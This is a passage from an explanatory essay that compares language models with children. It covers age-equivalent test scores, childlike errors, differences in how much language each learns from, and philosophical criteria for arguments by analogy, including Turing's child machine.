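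Sicilia and colleagues then built about 10,000 more word questions and graded them by the age at which people usually know the words. GPT-3.5 got 49% right for words that people know by age 7, and 45% for words they learn at 19. How hard a word was for people barely predicted how hard it was for this model. The researchers still estimated an age for the model by finding the point at which it did significantly worse than people would. The estimate was about 9 or 11, depending on which words they included.

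Age equivalents also exaggerate small differences near adulthood, when average scores change slowly. On the sentence-making subtest, a different prompt raised the score from 85% to 94% and the age equivalent by almost nine years. The lowest age in the table, from the social subtest, is misleading too, because that subtest includes gestures and starting conversations, which a text-only model that waits for prompts can't do.

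A later ChatGPT model scored 83% on the word items with or without the stopping rule, an age equivalent of 14 years 7 months. It no longer made long runs of mistakes early on, but it still scored below a three-year-old on social use. Sicilia and colleagues warn against reading any of these results as an intellectual age.

### How GPT-4 came to be 20

*CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) combined its results into a single age. The researchers wrote 1,220 multiple-choice questions about ten abilities from Piaget's theory, which divides development into four stages. In the first, babies learn that objects still exist when out of sight, and in the last, adolescents learn to reason from hypotheses and to plan. The researchers gave samples of the questions to people aged 6 to 20 and kept 141 of the 207 questionnaires, discarding those finished in under ten minutes.

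They corrected the scores for guessing, so that random answers average 0% and perfect ones score 100%. Then they fitted a formula that predicts a person's age from the average scores in the four stages. The formula worked well on people whose data they had not used to fit it, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between predicted and actual ages. These are some of the results for models.

| | Objects persist | Empathy | Deduction | Planning | Assigned age |
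|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | −4% | −3% | −1% | 14% | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 52% | 66% | 15% | 21% | 14.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 92% | 86% | 28% | 7% | 16.1 |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 90% | 99% | 59% | 20.0 |
| Adults | 100% | 84% | 100% | 96% | 21.5 |

Shah and Varma describe this as a finding about models like GPT-4o, but Wang and colleagues tested the older GPT-4. It deduced almost perfectly but planned much worse than adults, so its profile isn't that of a typical 20-year-old. OPT was assigned an age of six and a half, although it did worse than chance on questions about whether a ball is still on the table after someone covers it with a cloth.

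The formula itself explains how this happened. Wang and colleagues publish only the ratios of its weights, but the ages they assigned are enough to work out the rest. With each stage score S in per cent, it is approximately

age = 3.7 + 0.026 S₁ + 0.067 S₂ + 0.036 S₃ + 0.064 S₄.

A program that picks answers at random scores about zero in every stage, so the formula gives it an age of three years and eight months. A perfect score gives an age of about 23. If GPT-4 lost only its ability to plan, its planning score would fall by 59 points and its average for the fourth stage by about 20, but its age would fall only from 20.0 to 18.7. The formula makes no special allowance for such a case, because people who could deduce like adults but couldn't plan at all were presumably rare or absent among the 141.

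### Asking an agent to act its age

More recent work uses "cognitive age" in a different sense. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can behave like a child of a requested age, which would be useful in a tutor. The models clicked and typed in a web browser to complete ten tasks inspired by the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children.

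GPT-5.4 earned almost the same share of the available points when told to be 7 (53%) as when told to be 16 (52%). The researchers then scored it against the norms for each age. The results below use the usual IQ scale, where 100 is average and the standard deviation is 15.

| | Norms for age 7 | Norms for age 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 131 | 103 |
| Verbal | 180 | 137 |
| Working memory | 180 | 167 |
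| Visual reasoning | 70 | 52 |
| Processing speed | 79 | 68 |

GPT-5.4's overall score is ordinary for a sixteen-year-old, but hardly any sixteen-year-old scores 167 on memory and 52 on visual reasoning, as it did. The exact figures aren't very reliable, because the tasks are new and the norms come from a clinical scale, but that doesn't easily explain such a large gap between memory and visual reasoning.

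Shen and colleagues also wrote detailed instructions for each age group, based on how children speak and reason, and added limits on the agent's memory and reasoning. GPT-5.4's total score then rose steadily with the requested age, from 41% to 50%. Its language changed more readily than its memory. Even when playing a six- to eight-year-old, it recalled every sequence of digits. The researchers conclude that agents mostly imitate how children sound.

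### Comparing by task, by item and by wrong answer

In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan and colleagues compared models with children in three ways, each more detailed than the last. They didn't assign the models ages, although they asked in the subtitle whether your model is smarter than a fifth grader. Their data include 309,108 answers from 1,020 children in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada.

The six tasks were vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, completing a pattern of pictures (matrix reasoning), theory of mind, and telling a turned shape from its mirror image (mental rotation). The researchers tested 19 open vision-language models from the Gemma 4, InternVL 3.5, Qwen 3.5, SmolVLM 2 and TinyLLaVA families, the largest with 38 billion parameters. They also tested GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Developers have since released stronger models. Each model answered every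 item at least ten times, with the order of the options varied.

For each model, the researchers correlated its scores on the six tasks with the children's, which showed how far the same tasks were hard for both. The correlations were higher for larger and more accurate models. Even the highest were well below the correlation between two random halves of the children, mainly because those models did so well on vocabulary and so badly on mental rotation. With only six tasks, two such exceptions lower the correlation a lot.

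On mental rotation, every model scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, and none of the extra prompts the researchers tried on smaller models reliably helped. Specialised vision networks can do the task, so this isn't a limit on neural networks in general.

Within tasks, the correlations between item difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but modest. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, but the models did slightly better with solid ones. In mathematics, children struggled with multiplication and fractions, whereas models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics item in the comparison right, so the researchers couldn't tell which items were harder for them or calculate a correlation.

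For the finest comparison, the researchers looked at how often children and models chose each answer. They grouped children by ability, since abler children saw harder items, and measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ d ln(d / m),

where d is the proportion of children who choose an option, m is the proportion of the model's runs that choose it, and Σ adds up the options. D is zero when the proportions are identical. Suppose that 70% of children choose the right picture, 20% a related one, and 5% each of two unrelated ones. A model that also gets 70% but chooses the related picture 5% of the time and one unrelated picture 20% of the time has a D of about 0.21. An accuracy score would miss that difference.

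On mathematics, sentences and theory of mind, the smallest models best matched the less able children, who were often younger, and larger models matched the more able ones. On vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model than on its size.

This doesn't mean that small models think like young children. A child who guesses and an erratic model both spread their answers across the options, so their answers can match even if they have only uncertainty in common. The measure also heavily penalises a model for never choosing an option that some children choose, so a model can seem less childlike partly because it is consistent. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers replaced zeros with 10⁻¹². If 5% of children pick a picture and the model never does, that option alone adds about 1.2 to D, far more than the swap in the example. Even a model that would choose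 the picture 5% of the time has a 60% chance of never choosing it in ten runs.

Any age based on these tests would also depend on the prompt. In a preliminary study, the smallest Qwen model scored 30% on mathematics with a plain prompt and 57% when told to reason step by step. Tan and colleagues used one simple prompt throughout the main study, which makes the comparison between models fairer, but some models might have scored higher with a different prompt.

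### When children and models make the same mistake

In two studies, psychologists at the University of Amsterdam looked for childlike mistakes in language models. One study used verbal analogies, such as "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to …". Older children answer "chicken coop", but younger ones often ignore the horse and the stable and say "egg" because it goes with "chicken".

*Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 on 872 verbal analogies from a Dutch learning website. Each analogy had five answer options, all associated with its third word. Five of the models, including GPT-3, did about as well as 12-year-olds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 84% to 86%, about the same as adults.

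The researchers then removed the first pair of words, leaving only "chicken belongs to …". The three strongest models still chose the right option 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Johnson and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on association, as young children do. But adults got 57% right without the first pair, and that doesn't show that they ignore it when they have it. The result shows that many of the problems can be solved by association, but not that the models relied on it when given the full problem.

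When shown the whole analogy, Claude solved 80% of the problems it had failed without the first pair. GPT-4o solved 76% of the problems it had failed, and Gemini 73%. Twelve-year-olds got 40% to 44% right on the same problems. Seven-year-olds got 10% to 15%, which is worse than guessing, presumably because association led them to a wrong answer. Association therefore can't explain all of the strongest models' success.

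When models chose a wrong option, it usually wasn't the one most children chose. GPT-4o's and Gemini's mistakes were somewhat closer to those of adults, though only four adults answered each problem. A model could therefore get the same score as 12-year-olds while making different mistakes.

The other study, *Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2024), tested visitors to a science museum and a range of language models on simplified versions of the ARC grid puzzles. On the easier set of eight puzzles, children aged 3 to 5 solved 17%, those aged 6 to 8 solved 50%, and the models solved 33% on average. The models' scores are long out of date, since the models dated from January 2024 or earlier and o3 later scored well on the harder original puzzles.

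When they got a puzzle wrong, young children and weaker models often copied one of the grids they had seen, although the GPT models rarely did. Older children and adults more often had the right idea but made a slip, such as using the wrong colour, which the models seldom did. The models also combined grids in ways that people rarely did. The researchers had given them colours as numbers, and in one puzzle some models apparently subtracted teal (4) from purple (6) to get orange (2).

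A shared mistake is good evidence of a shared strategy only if other strategies would be unlikely to produce it. Copying is weak evidence because it can happen for many reasons. A four-year-old may copy a grid because she can't keep the whole puzzle in mind, while a language model may repeat it because text that has just appeared often appears again. Subtracting teal from purple to get orange is much more revealing, because it is hard to see how anyone would reach that answer by looking at the colours.

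Researchers can test a suspected strategy by changing the item so that different strategies lead to different mistakes. In the grid puzzles, they could give each colour a new number. A model that does arithmetic on the numbers should then produce a different wrong colour, whereas one that copies should still copy.

A model and a child can also get similar scores while making different mistakes. On false-belief tests, three-year-olds tend to overlook a character's mistaken belief, whereas davinci-003 tended to attribute mistaken beliefs to characters who had none. Assigning both a low mental age would hide this difference.

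### A profile instead of an age

A profile replaces the single age with a separate result for each ability. For GPT-3.5, it would show that the model repeated sentences as well as an adult but matched related words only as well as a seven-year-old. An overall age of 12 or 13 would hide this contrast, which led Sicilia and colleagues to suggest that such a model would suit jobs that involve retrieving information and be riskier where it has to infer what words mean.

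"Mathematics" may be too broad a category for a profile. In the invented Rasch example, the model needs separate entries for addition and fractions because no single ability level fits both. Researchers can keep dividing a category until the items in each part have roughly the same order of difficulty for the model as for children. If no division works, they can report scores on particular kinds of item without converting them to ages. In *CogToM*, several models did better on tasks that children master later, which suggests that theory of mind would need dividing too.

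Where the order does match, researchers could say that a model did better than, for example, 60% of eight-year-olds on vocabulary. Sicilia and colleagues note that clinicians often prefer percentiles like this to age equivalents. A child is compared with other children of her age, but researchers have to choose the comparison group for a model, and they should report it along with the model version and the prompt.

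Some entries would have no age. GPT 5.3 answered every mathematics item correctly, which shows only that its ability exceeds what those items can measure. It scored close to chance on mental rotation. Some five-year-olds may have done the same, but that is no reason to assign it an age of five. The entry for mental rotation should record that the test showed no sign of the ability.

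## Does it matter that a child learns from far fewer words?

A profile of a system's abilities doesn't show how much experience it needed to acquire them. Children need far less language than models do, and commentators often criticize the models for this. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, quotes Michael Frank, the Stanford psychologist who studied test formats with Hu. Frank said that toddlers start to speak in sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, but "if you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, you get a nonsense generator".

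DonanımHaber's Turkish news report on similar research is titled *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* ("Even the most advanced AI isn't yet as smart as a baby"). That title is about how clever the systems are, whereas Wilkins's is about how well they learn.

### Counting the words

Researchers estimate how much language children hear by extrapolating from samples. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts the upper limit at about a million words a month and the lower limit, for children who hear little talk, at about 100,000. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses an estimate of about 50 million words by the age of five. The table compares these figures with the amount of training text for three language models.

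| | Words or tokens | How many times more Llama 3 had |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, lower limit | 6 million | 2.5 million |
| Five-year-old, 2026 estimate | 50 million | 300,000 |
| Five-year-old, upper limit | 60 million | 250,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 37,500 |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 30 |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion | 15 |
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 1 |

If a token averages three-quarters of a word, Llama 3 was trained on about 225,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard. A child who heard a million words a month would need more than 900,000 years to hear that many. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and the gap may be larger for the newest models, but many companies keep the size of their training sets secret.

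Other estimates for children fall within Frank's range. On a Stanford Engineering podcast, he said that a 16-month-old has probably heard about 15 million words, close to his upper limit. A Princeton team that recorded one child at home almost every day for two years counted roughly 10 million words a year, which would come to 50 million by her fifth birthday.

### Slow learners can still learn

If one pupil needs ten lessons to learn to swim 50 metres and another needs a hundred, their teacher can see who learned faster, but both get the same certificate.

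We can state the comparison more exactly. If N(a) is the number of words a learner needs to reach a level of ability a, a child's advantage in learning is

N_model(a) / N_child(a).

The ratio compares how many words a model and a child each need to reach the same level of ability. So anyone who says that a model needed 300,000 times as many words as a child to learn something concedes that the model learned it. If the model never reaches that level, the ratio is undefined, and we need to test the model to find out whether it does.

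The ratio of 300,000 isn't the right figure for any particular ability, either. Llama 3's training text included computer programs and many languages that a five-year-old has never heard. The total amount of text is therefore only an upper limit on how much the model needed to learn English word order, for example. Researchers can find the actual amount by training models on less text.

The amount of training text does affect how we should interpret a test, since a model trained on more text is more likely to have already seen the test questions. A model that learns slowly may also struggle with unfamiliar material, because if it needed thousands of examples to learn one thing, it may need thousands more to learn the next. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the model can learn something new from a short lesson.

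The gap gives engineers a reason to look for better designs. In *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, the psychologist Caroline Rowland suggests that machines may need a new design "from the ground up" to learn language as well as people do.

### Grammar from ten million words

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers build the best model they can from a limited amount of language. One track allows up to 10 million words and another up to 100 million. At Frank's upper rate, a child would hear 10 million words in ten months and 100 million in just over eight years.

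The main test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences like the one about Rachelle and her chair. Researchers score a model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences in each pair. Bazin and colleagues reviewed the first three rounds of the challenge, up to 2025, along with related studies.

| | Words in the training text | Score on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 50% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
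| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Adults, individually | | Close to 90% |
| Adults, answers combined | | 96% |

GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, still had the highest scores of the models in the review. It learned partly by predicting the next token and partly by filling in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. ELC-BERT, which only filled in hidden tokens, beat GPT-2 after training on a tenth as many words. How a network learns can therefore matter more than a tenfold difference in how much text it gets. But filling gaps may suit this test better than conversation, because speakers have to produce a sentence without seeing how it ends.

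The models did much worse on the constructions at the centre of an old argument about how children learn grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to work out the grammar of their language unless inborn constraints guide them. For example, to turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a child should say "Can the dog that is barking swim?" But simple questions such as "Can the dog swim?" also fit a cruder rule: move the first auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "is", to the front. That rule would wrongly produce "Is the dog that barking can swim?"

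GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words hardly did better than chance on questions like this. GPT-2 scored 65% on a wider set of rare constructions after training on 10 million words. In another study, networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children didn't learn the right rule for questions either.

Some researchers have claimed that language models refute Chomsky's argument, since they learn grammar without inborn rules. Bazin and colleagues reply that no model has yet done this with only as much language as a child gets. They rightly don't conclude that inborn grammar is necessary, because the failures might come from the network's design, or from the models' lack of everything else a child has, such as the ability to see a dog.

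Comparing word counts also favours the models in one respect, because researchers usually run the same text through the network several times. Since 2025 the challenge has allowed up to ten passes. Ten passes through 100 million words make a billion words of practice, twenty times what a five-year-old has heard. The organisers defended repetition on the grounds that people can return to their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify this idea, which assumes a lot about how children learn grammar.

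The type of language differs too. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from the BabyLM collection and the rest from other sources, so only about 19% of it was transcribed speech. A young child's input is nearly all speech, including stories adults read aloud.

These scores are compatible with Frank's remark about a nonsense generator. A small model can detect the error in "that chairs" and still be unable to write a sensible paragraph. It seems to need much less text to learn some parts of grammar than to learn conversation, so the amount of data a language model needs depends on what it is learning.

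### A model for each child

Other researchers train networks on what particular children have seen and heard. Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and their colleagues trained one on recordings from Sam, an Australian boy who wore a head camera now and then from six months old until just after his second birthday. MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024) reports that the network learned from 61 hours of video, about 1% of Sam's waking hours. The researchers paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 things people said at the time.

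Training pulled the network's representations of a word and an object closer if the two often occurred together, and pushed them apart if they didn't. The pairings were unreliable. In one frame, Sam was looking at a shape sorter while a parent talked about string. Even so, the network learned to match a number of words with the right objects.

If the utterances averaged five words, Sam's recordings contained fewer than 200,000 words. So a network can learn the names of some things from very little speech, without any built-in knowledge of language. Learning names is only a small part of learning to talk, and the network didn't have to form sentences or answer anyone.

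The Princeton project collected much more: *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes recordings of 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, about 1.18 million hours in all. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) reports training a separate model for each of eight children, on 6 to 27 million words each. *Science* has since published the study, according to a report on a Russian science site (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026, *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*).

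The models learned from sound instead of text. One part of each model split the sound into 20-millisecond pieces and assigned each piece one of 512 labels, which it learned on its own. A second part learned to predict the next label, much as a language model predicts the next token. The models went through each child's recordings in order, day by day.

A model for a girl called Coral in the study learned to distinguish 38 of the 39 English speech sounds. It also learned nearly all of 649 common words at about the same pace as Coral. Across the eight children, the models reached each stage of vocabulary growth on average 22 days before or after the child did.

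That agreement is less impressive because Raviv and colleagues had adjusted each model to its child. They used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set how often the model updated its network, and the age at which the child knew half the list to time a change in its learning rate. They also chose the amount of repetition that gave the best match. The 22 days therefore measure how closely one design can be fitted to eight children. To show that the recordings predict a child's progress, the researchers would need to choose all the settings before looking at her vocabulary.

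The researchers also measured word knowledge differently in children and models. Parents reported which words their child understood. A model got credit for a word if it had confidently predicted most of the word's sound on at least 15 occasions. A model could predict the sound of "ball" without connecting it to balls, since it had no pictures. The models' audio was also unusually clean, because software read out transcripts of the recordings without the noise, overlapping voices and natural intonation of a home.

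In one of the study's most informative tests, Coral's model heard each day's speech only once and learned few words. It needed 25 to 30 exposures a day, made up of the day's speech and repeated extracts from earlier days. The researchers compare this to the brain reactivating memories during sleep, but such reactivation doesn't show that a baby's brain goes over a day's speech 25 times. Even if it did, and we counted each repetition, Llama 3 would still have received about 12,000 times as much language as a five-year-old.

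With only a tenth of Coral's recordings, the model learned none of the 649 words in two years. A tenth of 10 million words a year is about 83,000 a month, which is close to Frank's lower limit for children. Children who hear that little still learn to talk. This suggests that children get more from each word than the model did, unless thinning out the recordings made them harder to learn from than the speech in a quiet home.

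Researchers at Meta, Stanford, the University of Tokyo and the École Normale Supérieure have set up the EgoBabyVLM challenge, based on about 1,000 hours of video from children's head cameras. DonanımHaber reports that vision-language models did worse than expected when given this messy footage instead of tidy data. In 2026, Frank's group also tried a new kind of model on similar recordings, and it reportedly did better at learning about cause and effect and how things change over time.

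### Is evolution a child's pretraining?

Frank offers three explanations for the gap, all of which could be partly true. The first is that evolution prepares the brain before a child hears anything. Some people go further and call evolution the child's pretraining. If they are right, a five-year-old has had hundreds of millions of years of pretraining, and the comparison with Llama 3 looks quite different.

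Babies' brains seem to have useful structure very early. The Irish Times' *Babies can categorise objects better at two months than previously known* (2026) reports on a study in which researchers scanned 130 two-month-olds while they looked at pictures from 12 categories, including cats, trees and shopping carts. The babies' brain activity reflected the categories. Evolution can't have prepared babies to recognise shopping carts specifically, so they must have been grouping things in some more general way. They could have been born with this ability or developed it in two months of looking around.

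The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI* that people are "intelligent from the start". The BabyLM and Princeton results don't show how much of this intelligence is specific to language. The Princeton models learned the sounds of English from random starting settings, which suggests that babies needn't be born knowing those sounds. Questions like the one about the barking dog are still hard for small models.

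As a claim about data, the comparison with pretraining runs into the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each of which can be one of four, so it can store at most

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

or 750 megabytes. LaMDA's 137 billion adjustable numbers take up 274 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 300 times as much. Most of the genome also has nothing to do with the brain. Pretraining can store the capital of Texas in a network, but as Alexander pointed out, a genome can't even contain the words of someone's native language.

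Evolution also gets much less feedback than pretraining. A network receives a penalty for every token it predicts, whereas natural selection depends on which individuals survive and how many children they have. The number of years of evolution is therefore a poor measure of how much a newborn has learned.

Alexander compares evolution to the company that designs the model. Over several decades, engineers tried many kinds of network and kept the ones that learned well. Nobody counts the data from those experiments as part of Llama 3's training. If we count evolution as part of the child's training, we should count this search as part of the model's.

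Children are born with some structure already in place, which may well explain part of why they need far fewer words than language models do. But they still learn quickly, even if their genes are the reason.

### What comes in through the eyes

Frank's second explanation is that children see and touch the things people talk about, while a text-only model has to infer them from words. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *The Language of Little Ones*, infants receive "millions of bits of data at every moment".

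This leads to another reply, that a child takes in more data than a model once we count bytes instead of words. We can check it with rough figures. Suppose each eye sends the brain 10 million bits a second, which is 1.25 megabytes, and a child is awake for 12 hours a day. In five years she is awake for about 79 million seconds, so her eyes send

2 × 1.25 MB × 79 million ≈ 200 terabytes.

At about four bytes a token, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to 60 terabytes. On these assumptions, the child has taken in about three times as much data as the model, although she has heard only a tiny fraction as many words. A different estimate of how much the eye transmits could easily change that ratio by a factor of ten.

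The calculation treats all bytes as equally useful. Much of what a child sees in one second is the same as what she saw the second before, and looking at the living room all afternoon doesn't teach her verbs. Similarly, a year of video of a bookshelf would contain far more bytes than the books do. Text has far more useful information per byte because people have already chosen what was worth writing down.

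Sight is probably more important for some abilities than for others. It can plausibly teach a child which objects will roll and what happens when a cup tips over. It can't be essential for grammar, because children who are born blind learn to talk. They still have touch, hearing and people to talk to, so their case doesn't show whether other senses help.

The experiments with Sam's recordings show that pictures can help teach a network what words refer to. Researchers could test whether pictures also reduce the number of words it needs by training the same network on the same speech with and without the video. The results from EgoBabyVLM suggest that the video will help only if the network is good at learning from it.

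### Someone to talk to

The third explanation is that children learn language from people who respond to them. Adults simplify their speech and talk about whatever the child is looking at. The child can also try something and see how people respond, much as she can try things when she explores a blicket machine.

Babies often take the lead in these exchanges. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Psychology Professor Casey Lew-Williams Seeks to Understand Babies’ Brains* describes a study of parents and babies at play, in which the babies' brain activity tended to run slightly ahead of their parents'. Lew-Williams and his colleagues also found that children learn a word earlier if adults vary it, for example by also calling a dog a "doggy" and a "woof-woof". Both findings fit the idea that interaction helps children learn, but neither measures how many fewer words a child needs as a result.

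Training on speech to children gives language models no consistent advantage. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as on the same amount of Wikipedia. In another study, GPT-2 did better with a more childlike mixture of texts than with Wikipedia. Perhaps such speech is useful to children because of what a transcript leaves out, such as pointing, eye contact and the fact that the adult is answering the child, rather than because its sentences are simple.

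Evidence from children is also mixed. In studies of children learning English, speech addressed to the child seems to matter a great deal, while overheard speech has little effect. But Tsimane children, in a forager-farmer society in Bolivia, hear very little speech addressed to them and learn their language anyway.

As evidence from models, Frank mentions that feedback from people probably made products like ChatGPT much better at responding appropriately. But that feedback came after pretraining on an enormous amount of text, so we can't tell from it whether a model that could interact from the beginning would need less text.

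### Would easier tests close the gap?

Part of the gap may also come from unequal tests. Frank points out that researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help, and give models complicated reasoning problems. A model trained on 50 million words might look more capable if its tests were as easy as a five-year-old's.

One experiment supports this. Researchers had a large language model write TinyStories, a collection of children's stories with a small vocabulary, and small models trained on it showed surprising competence. A limited vocabulary and simple plots leave less to learn. But the model that wrote the stories had learned from a huge amount of text, so the small models indirectly benefited from that text.

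Easier tests can't explain the whole gap, because adults do well on most tests that researchers give models. Even the heavy reader in the table has encountered tens of thousands of times fewer words than Llama 3.

No children took BLiMP, and its human score comes from 20 adults who each judged 335 pairs. Bazin and colleagues defend comparing models with adults by citing studies suggesting that, by age five, children process grammar much as adults do. That makes the comparison reasonable, but results from children on similar sentences would make it safer.

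### A whole childhood or one lesson

The comparison so far has been between a child's whole life and a model's pretraining. But people who ask whether a child learns faster are often thinking of something smaller, such as a toddler who picks up a word after hearing it a few times.

The psychologist Linda Smith has studied how this might happen. AIhub's *NeurIPS2023 invited talk Linda Smith on young humans and self-generated experience* (2024) describes her team's work on how often babies see and hear the names of 40 kinds of early-recognised object at mealtimes. Some objects, such as chairs, were in view nearly all the time, and others, such as pizza, only occasionally. Adults rarely said the names of any of them. But at some meals an object was present and somebody named it several times. Smith thinks one such meal can be enough for a child to learn the word.

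By then the baby has spent months looking at things and listening to people, and she needed that experience as well as the one meal. Pretraining gives a model a background too, so the fair comparison is with what a trained model can learn from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Shanahan's "crick, crack, cruck" is a very short example of this. In Lampinen's study, a few examples were enough to bring models up to human scores on nested sentences. But two solved examples didn't help models with the picture puzzles in *KiVA*.

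Frank wrote in 2023 that this ability seems to appear only after training on very large amounts of text, and that models trained on a child's amount of data don't have it. If that is right, a model can learn very slowly during pretraining and quickly afterwards. Children combine slow and quick learning from an early age. Even a child who has heard little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

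A lesson in a prompt also doesn't last the way a child's does. It leaves the model's network unchanged, so it has no effect on a new conversation unless the software saves the text and supplies it again. A child may forget a new word too, but she can also remember it later without being taught it again.

The fair comparison depends on the question. Linguists who want to know what a brain must already have to learn language, and engineers who want to train models on less data, should compare the whole of childhood with pretraining. Someone who wants to know how a trained model will cope with an unfamiliar task should compare what a child and the model each learn from a single lesson. For example, a researcher could show a child and a vision-language model an invented object with an invented name a few times, then ask both to pick out new examples of it, immediately and again the next day.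 If the model can keep notes during the real task, the test should allow that too.

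## What makes an analogy between a child and a model a good one?

People who compare a model with a child usually want to draw a further conclusion, such as that the model's mistakes will disappear with time or that it is too simple to do harm. They are arguing by analogy, which means inferring a similarity they haven't checked from ones they know about. Philosophers have worked out ways to tell good arguments of this kind from bad ones.

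### Life on Mars and a mouse's tail

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, and that several have moons. From these similarities, he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that the other planets had living inhabitants too.

In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the case in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains her method and uses terms it credits to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the known likenesses, and the negative analogy is the known differences. The neutral analogy is the facts about the familiar case that may or may not hold in the other. The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy. The table applies these three categories to Reid's argument,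 using what we now know about Mars, and to an argument the pharmacologist Schaumann made in 1934.

| | Earth and Mars | Morphine and meperidine |
|---|---|---|
| Known likenesses | Both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon | Similar chemical structure; both make a mouse's tail curve into an S |
| Known differences | Mars is colder and has much thinner air | Morphine comes from poppies, meperidine from a laboratory |
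| Open point | Does Mars support life? | Does meperidine relieve pain? |

Meperidine turned out to be an effective painkiller. Schaumann had no more similarities to go on than Reid, but his were more relevant to the conclusion. Researchers had seen the curved tail only with morphine, so it suggested that the two drugs acted on the body in the same way. A planet can do everything on Reid's list and still be too cold or too dry for life. The differences were also less relevant in Schaumann's case, because where a drug comes from doesn't affect whether it relieves pain, while cold and thin air matter a great deal to living things.

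Hesse required the similarities to be causally related to the conclusion, and she ruled out arguments in which the two cases differ in an essential way. According to the encyclopedia, both conditions are slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between these twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal, but they occurred together so regularly that the prediction was worth testing.

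Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, proposes two conditions that allow for such cases. First, the similarities must be clearly connected to the conclusion in the familiar case. Second, there must be no critical difference that would prevent the same connection in the other case. For a child and a model, this means asking why something is true of children and then whether that reason applies to models. The answer can differ from one conclusion to the next, so we can't settle once and for all whether models are like children.

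### Turing's child machine

The comparison is much older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing Test, Alan Turing suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. He guessed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. An experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared the machine's design with heredity and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection, much as Scott Alexander later compared AI companies with evolution.

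Similarly, developers now train networks from random initial settings and keep the designs that learn well. Turing also expected that the teacher would often not know what was going on inside the pupil, and researchers now need special tools to find out how Claude adds numbers.

Turing planned to use rewards and punishments but saw that they convey little information, since a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to give instructions in some language as well. Developers avoid the same problem by starting with pretraining, where the text supplies the right answer at every token, and they add rewards later, when the model can already write.

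Turing was less accurate about the amount of teaching. He assumed, as a first approximation, that the machine would need about as much as a human child, but language models get far more language than any child hears. A schoolteacher also chooses the next lesson based on how the pupil is doing, while pretraining hardly ever adjusts to the model's progress.

### A library instead of a pupil

Some researchers think a language model is the wrong kind of thing to compare with a child. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025) that large models are not intelligent agents and that making them bigger won't change that. The researchers come from political science, psychology, statistics and sociology.

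People and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it. They build models of that world, revise them as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. According to Farrell and colleagues, large models instead summarise what people have written and let others use it in new ways. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Writing, print and libraries also give people access to what others know, and so do markets, because a price sums up information from many buyers and sellers.

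The statistician Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind. He and Farrell argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They add that people have long talked about nations and bureaucracies as if they were agents too.

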